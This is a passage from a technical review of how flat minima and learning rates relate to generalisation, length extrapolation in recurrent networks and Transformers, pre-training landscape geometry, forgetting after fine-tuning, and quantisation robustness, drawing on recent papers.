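The counterexamples so far rely on networks whose loss surface has many separate minima. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, proved that flat minima can also generalise poorly when the loss is convex, meaning that its surface is a single bowl. They used a very strict definition of flatness, in which the loss is zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

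In their construction, each of the n training examples is a list of 2^n random bits zᵢ, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model has one weight wᵢ for each bit and one extra weight u, and its loss on an example is

½ · max(0, √(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + u²) − ρ)²

When a bit is 0 in an example, the loss on that example does not depend on the corresponding weight. With ten examples, each has 1,024 bits, and the chance that at least one bit is 0 in all ten is 63%. Suppose there is such a bit, and let ρ = 0.1.

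Setting the weight for that bit to 1 and all the others to 0 gives zero training loss, and the loss stays at zero for any change in the weights of up to 0.1. But the bit is 1 in half of all new examples, where the loss is 0.405, so the average loss on new data is about 0.2. Setting u to 0.1 and all the other weights to 0 gives zero loss on new data, but this minimum is sharp, since any further increase in u raises the loss. The curvature of this loss never exceeds 1, so both minima are stable at any learning rate below 2.

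Setting every weight to 0 also gives a flat minimum, and this one has zero loss on new data. Flatness therefore does not distinguish minima that generalise well from those that generalise poorly in this example. It is an open question whether there is a convex problem in which every flat minimum generalises poorly.

Schliserman and colleagues asked whether training methods that look for flat minima avoid those that generalise poorly. They first analysed a version of SAM that finds the exact worst loss within a radius r at each step, rather than an estimate. In some problems, this method reaches a flat minimum, but the loss on new data after T steps is at least proportional to η²(r − ρ)²T. If r exceeds ρ by about 1/√T and η is constant, this loss does not shrink however long training runs. Plain gradient descent, with a suitable step size and number of steps, achieves the best possible rate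 for this class of problems.

Ordinary SAM can provably end at a sharp minimum even though a flat one exists. Its test loss also has a similar proven lower bound, η²r²T, for problems with no flat region (ρ = 0).

These are worst-case results, and the constructions need far more weights than any real network has. The first needs more than 10³⁰ weights for 100 examples. The lower limits for the exact method apply only when its search radius is larger than the flat region, and they do not predict how SAM behaves on typical data.

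## Sequence models tested beyond their training conditions

The theorems on two-layer networks concern test loss on data that resembles the training data. Sequence models, which process text and other ordered data, may receive inputs longer than any in training, and developers often change their weights later by training them further or storing them at lower precision. Good test loss on similar data does not guarantee good behaviour on different data or tolerance to changes in the weights, and a learning rate that improves one of these three can harm another.

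### A recurrent network that fails on longer sequences

A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and keeps a summary of it in a list of numbers, the hidden state h. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, studied the simplest kind, which has no nonlinear functions. After each observation y, it computes

h_new = W₁h + W₂y

prediction of the next observation = W₃h_new

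The same recurrent matrix W₁ acts on the hidden state at every step.

Their data came from a simulated system that produces two noisy measurements per step. They trained networks with 128 hidden units on the first 4, 8 or 16 steps of 16,384 sequences, using full batches and squared-error loss. They then tested the networks on 4,096 new sequences of 10,000 steps. Training runs at every learning rate started from the same weights and stopped when the loss was within about 10⁻⁷ of the lowest possible value.

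The prediction is a weighted sum of past observations. The observation from i steps back has the weight

Mᵢ = W₃W₁ⁱW₂

Training on T steps involves only the weights M₀ to M_(T−1). The loss is a convex quadratic function of these weights, and a network this wide can produce any values for them. All global minima therefore have the same first T weights and make identical predictions up to the training length. They differ only in how they weight older observations, so any difference in performance appears only on longer sequences.

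The runs at η = 0.016 and 0.017 stayed below the edge of stability, and on long sequences they predicted almost as well as the Kalman predictor, the best possible predictor for this system. Every run that ended at the edge of stability did worse, with an error that either levelled off above the best possible value or grew without limit. Among these runs, larger learning rates led to flatter minima and worse predictions.

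### The spectral radius

The spectral radius of a matrix is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Since Mᵢ contains the i-th power of W₁, the spectral radius of W₁ controls whether the influence of an old observation fades or grows. Suppose that there is one measurement per step and that training on two steps fixes M₀ = 0.5 and M₁ = 0.4. The formulas 0.5 × 0.8ⁱ and 0.125 × 1.1ⁱ + 0.375 × 0.7ⁱ both fit:

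| Steps back | Weight, spectral radius 0.8 | Weight, spectral radius 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.335 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,723 |

Two-step sequences cannot distinguish these networks, but at a spectral radius of 1.1 an observation from 100 steps ago swamps the prediction.

Kamber and Parhi measured the spectral radius over only the eigenvalues that both respond to the input and affect the output. Among the runs at the edge of stability, this radius increased with the learning rate. Where the error grew without limit, the weights Mᵢ grew exponentially, and faster at larger learning rates. The random starting matrix has a spectral radius of only about 0.58, so this exponential growth came from training.

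The explanation for why a larger learning rate should favour a larger spectral radius is still a hypothesis. Kamber and Parhi prove an exact formula for λmax at every global minimum, and two results that rule out a simple link between λmax and the spectral radius. First, rescaling W₂ against W₃, as Dinh and colleagues did with layers, can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing its spectral radius. Second, for any positive spectral radius, there is a global minimum that has it.

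They therefore consider the lowest sharpness available at each spectral radius. They hypothesise that this value never rises as the radius grows, and falls at least somewhere. If so, the limit λmax ≤ 2/η would exclude minima with a small spectral radius, and a larger η could raise this cut-off but never lower it. They do not prove the hypothesis. Even if it is true, it would explain only why small radii become unavailable, not which of the remaining minima gradient descent reaches.

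A recurrent network can have a large spectral radius even where the curvature of its training loss is low. For example, one hidden direction could grow by a factor of 1.1 per step but initially contribute only 10⁻⁶ to the prediction. After 16 steps it would still contribute less than 10⁻⁵, so it would have almost no effect on a training loss computed over 16 steps or on the Hessian of that loss. After 150 steps it would contribute 1.6.

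This is a counterexample to the idea that flatter minima generalise better only if generalisation includes sequences longer than those used in training, because all the minima have the same test loss on new sequences of the training length. The experiment varied curvature only through the learning rate, on one simulated system, so it does not show that flatness itself caused the failures.

The practical motivation is Mamba, a family of recurrent language models. Kamber and Parhi tested published Mamba models on text longer than the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) used in training. The first two versions made worse predictions beyond that length at every model size. Kamber and Parhi did not vary the learning rate in these models, so we don't know whether it contributes to the problem.

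### Longer problems for Transformers

An earlier result on Transformers suggests the opposite. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained language models to say whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. They trained on strings of up to about 20 bits and tested on strings of up to 40. Models with the same architecture and data, and roughly the same loss on short strings, performed very differently on longer ones depending on the learning rate and batch size. The larger learning rates worked best, provided that training stayed stable.

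The two results are compatible because the models fail in different ways. A Transformer does not apply the same matrix once per position, so errors cannot compound through a spectral radius as they do in a recurrent network. Anil and colleagues concluded that their models counted the ones in the string instead of tracking parity bit by bit, and that this shortcut did not carry over to new lengths. They did not measure curvature, so their result concerns the learning rate, not flat minima. Larger rates did not solve the problem. When they trained on 30-bit strings with 10 to 20 ones, accuracy on 30-bit strings with more or fewer ones was no better than guessing.

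Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained Transformers to add integers. With a suitable data format and position encoding, the models could handle inputs 2.5 times as long as those in training, but performance varied widely with the initial weights and the order of the training data. Comparisons of learning rates on longer inputs therefore need many random seeds.

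Other settings that help on familiar data can harm performance on longer inputs. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers with 400 million weights on passages of about 2,000 tokens. With weight decay, performance on longer text peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without it, the peak came at 44,000 steps and the score on a benchmark of long-text tasks was 55% higher, though this score later fell by almost half. Weight decay made Harwani's networks generalise in modular addition, where test and training problems had the same length.

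### Wide and deep basins in pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked curvature during this stage in Transformers with 93 and 170 million weights. Sharpness started very low, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply, whereas small networks sharpen progressively. When the researchers raised the learning rate to its peak in only 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled, with higher spikes at larger rates. For peak rates between about 0.0005 and 0.004, the best length of this warm-up grew in proportion to the peak.

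They explain the spikes by a stability limit like 2/η. They trained with AdamW, for which that limit applies to curvature after the optimiser has rescaled each weight's gradient, but they plotted eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian. Their explanation is plausible, but the plots do not test it directly.

Later in training, the amount of gradient noise matters more. Their theory, which assumes very small steps, gives the long-run probability of finding the weights in basin i as proportional to

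exp(−Lᵢ/τ) / √det Hᵢ

where Lᵢ is the loss at the bottom of the basin, Hᵢ is the Hessian there, and τ is a noise level proportional to η/B. A wide basin has a small determinant and so a higher probability.

Suppose one basin is deeper by 0.01 and the other is wider, with a factor 1/√det H that is 2.7 times as large. Training spends 73% of its time in the deep basin at τ = 0.005 and 38% at τ = 0.02. If the basins were equally deep, τ would cancel and more noise would not strengthen the preference for the wide one, so in this model noise favours width only by making depth matter less.

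Zhou and colleagues trained models for 20,480 steps with batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. The largest batches led to a narrower basin and a lower loss on new text of the same kind. Part of that advantage came from data, because training with the largest batch used 16 times as much text as training with the smallest. A better test changed the noise partway through training. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or doing each by a factor of four gave nearly the same loss curves. Dividing only the learning rate by four gave a different curve. These results support η/B as the controlling quantity.

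The preference for deep basins differs from the findings on small image networks because the goal differs. Many of the image networks fitted every training example, so only the gap between training and test loss distinguished them. The language models had far too few weights to memorise their text, and a lower training loss also meant a lower loss on new text.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a narrower task, such as writing code or following instructions. It usually makes the model worse at what it could do before, an effect known as forgetting. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ from a point where the gradient is small, the loss on the original text rises by about

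½ΔᵀHΔ

which is half the squared distance moved times the curvature in that direction. The old picture of a wide and a narrow valley fits this case better than it fits test error. The surface stays where it is and the weights really do move, so nobody has to assume that the test loss is a shifted copy of the training loss.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether pre-training a model to a flatter minimum reduces forgetting. They trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on five datasets at a range of learning rates. They compared models that had reached the same loss on the new task. After fine-tuning on code, a 60-million-weight model's loss on its pre-training text had risen by about 0.5 if it was pre-trained with AdamW and by 0.1 if it was pre-trained with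 SAM.

Before fine-tuning, the models trained with SAM had similar or slightly worse loss on ordinary text. Watts and colleagues also compared models that had the same loss before fine-tuning, and SAM still led to less forgetting. This control rules out the possibility that SAM helps only by slowing down training.

The learning rate had a similar effect without any explicit penalty on curvature:

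- A higher peak learning rate in pre-training reduced forgetting on the code dataset at every increase they tried, even where it made the original model worse.
- A shorter final phase of lowering the rate also reduced forgetting. The best length was 5% of training, the shortest they tried, while 20% gave the best original model.

To see whether curvature explained these gains, the team measured it along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. Both SAM and higher peak rates lowered this curvature. But the quadratic formula usually overestimated the rise in loss, especially for models trained on more text and at higher fine-tuning rates. Curvature therefore gives only a rough upper limit on forgetting.

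### Storing the weights in four bits

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, which changes every weight slightly. This directly tests the premise of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's coding argument for flat minima. For 60-million-weight models trained on 24 billion tokens, Watts and colleagues found that four-bit storage raised the loss by 0.14 after AdamW training and by 0.08 after SAM. At the largest training budgets, SAM cut this increase by a factor of two to three. Raising the peak learning rate also reduced it, up to 0.003, the highest rate they tried and ten times the best rate for the model before quantisation.

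To limit SAM's extra computation, they also tried using it only in the final phase of training, while the learning rate falls. They applied it to OLMo-2-1B, an existing model with about a billion weights, for another 50 billion tokens and compared it with the usual recipe. Before later changes to the models, the average benchmark score was 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without. The table shows how much less of its score the SAM model lost after those changes.

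| Later change | Reduction in lost score with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | no improvement |
| Four-bit storage | 40% |

The gains therefore hold in a model of useful size but not on every dataset, and the team does not know why music is an exception. These results are good evidence that flatter models tolerate changes to their weights, but they do not support the flat-minima hypothesis as a claim about test loss, because the more tolerant models were no better on new text before their weights were changed.

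### Catastrophic overtraining

Pre-training a language model for longer can improve it but make it worse after fine-tuning, an effect that Springer and colleagues named catastrophic overtraining in 2025. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that much of this effect comes from lowering the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, as developers usually do, and not from the extra text alone.

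Testing this required measuring the sharpness of models with billions of weights, for which calculating the Hessian's eigenvalues would have taken too much computing power. Rofin and colleagues instead added random Gaussian noise to all the weights and measured how much the predictions changed on pre-training text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They checked on a 14-million-weight model that this estimate reflects true sharpness.

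For small noise of standard deviation σ, the estimate is about σ²/2 times the trace of the Fisher information matrix. With cross-entropy loss, this matrix is the part of the Hessian that remains if one treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights. The estimate is therefore more like a measure of the average curvature over all directions than of λmax, which the 2/η limit restricts.

They applied it to saved copies of five language models from different stages of pre-training, and estimated sharpness rose as the learning rate fell. The clearest cases were Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of training and then lowered it. Sharpness stayed level during the constant phase and climbed steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning and the change in the model's internal features increased at the same point.

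Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they did not train the same model with and without the final cut. Watts and colleagues partly address this by varying the length of the final phase in otherwise similar runs, and they found less forgetting when it was shorter. Together, the two studies make a good case that lowering the learning rate contributes to overtraining, but they do not show that it is the only cause.

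During fine-tuning itself, the learning rate has the opposite effect. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights on conversations and compared runs that had reached the same training loss. Models fine-tuned at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their features changed more. The CLIP models in the earlier ranking study showed the same pattern on shifted images.

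Their explanation is that the features change in proportion to the step size, while the drop in loss grows more slowly. If a step of size a changes the features by a, it might lower the loss by a − sa²/2, where s is the curvature. With s = 1, lowering the loss by one unit changes the features by a total of about 1.1 in steps of 0.2 and by 2 in steps of 1, assuming the changes add up. Raising s increases this total just as raising the step size does, so a sharper pretrained model should forget more at a given fine-tuning rate. In their measurements, copies from later in pre-training did behave like copies fine-tuned at a higher rate.

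The comparison holds the loss constant on the fine-tuning data, not on new conversations. It therefore shows that small steps preserve more of the original model, but not how well the resulting model performs the new task.
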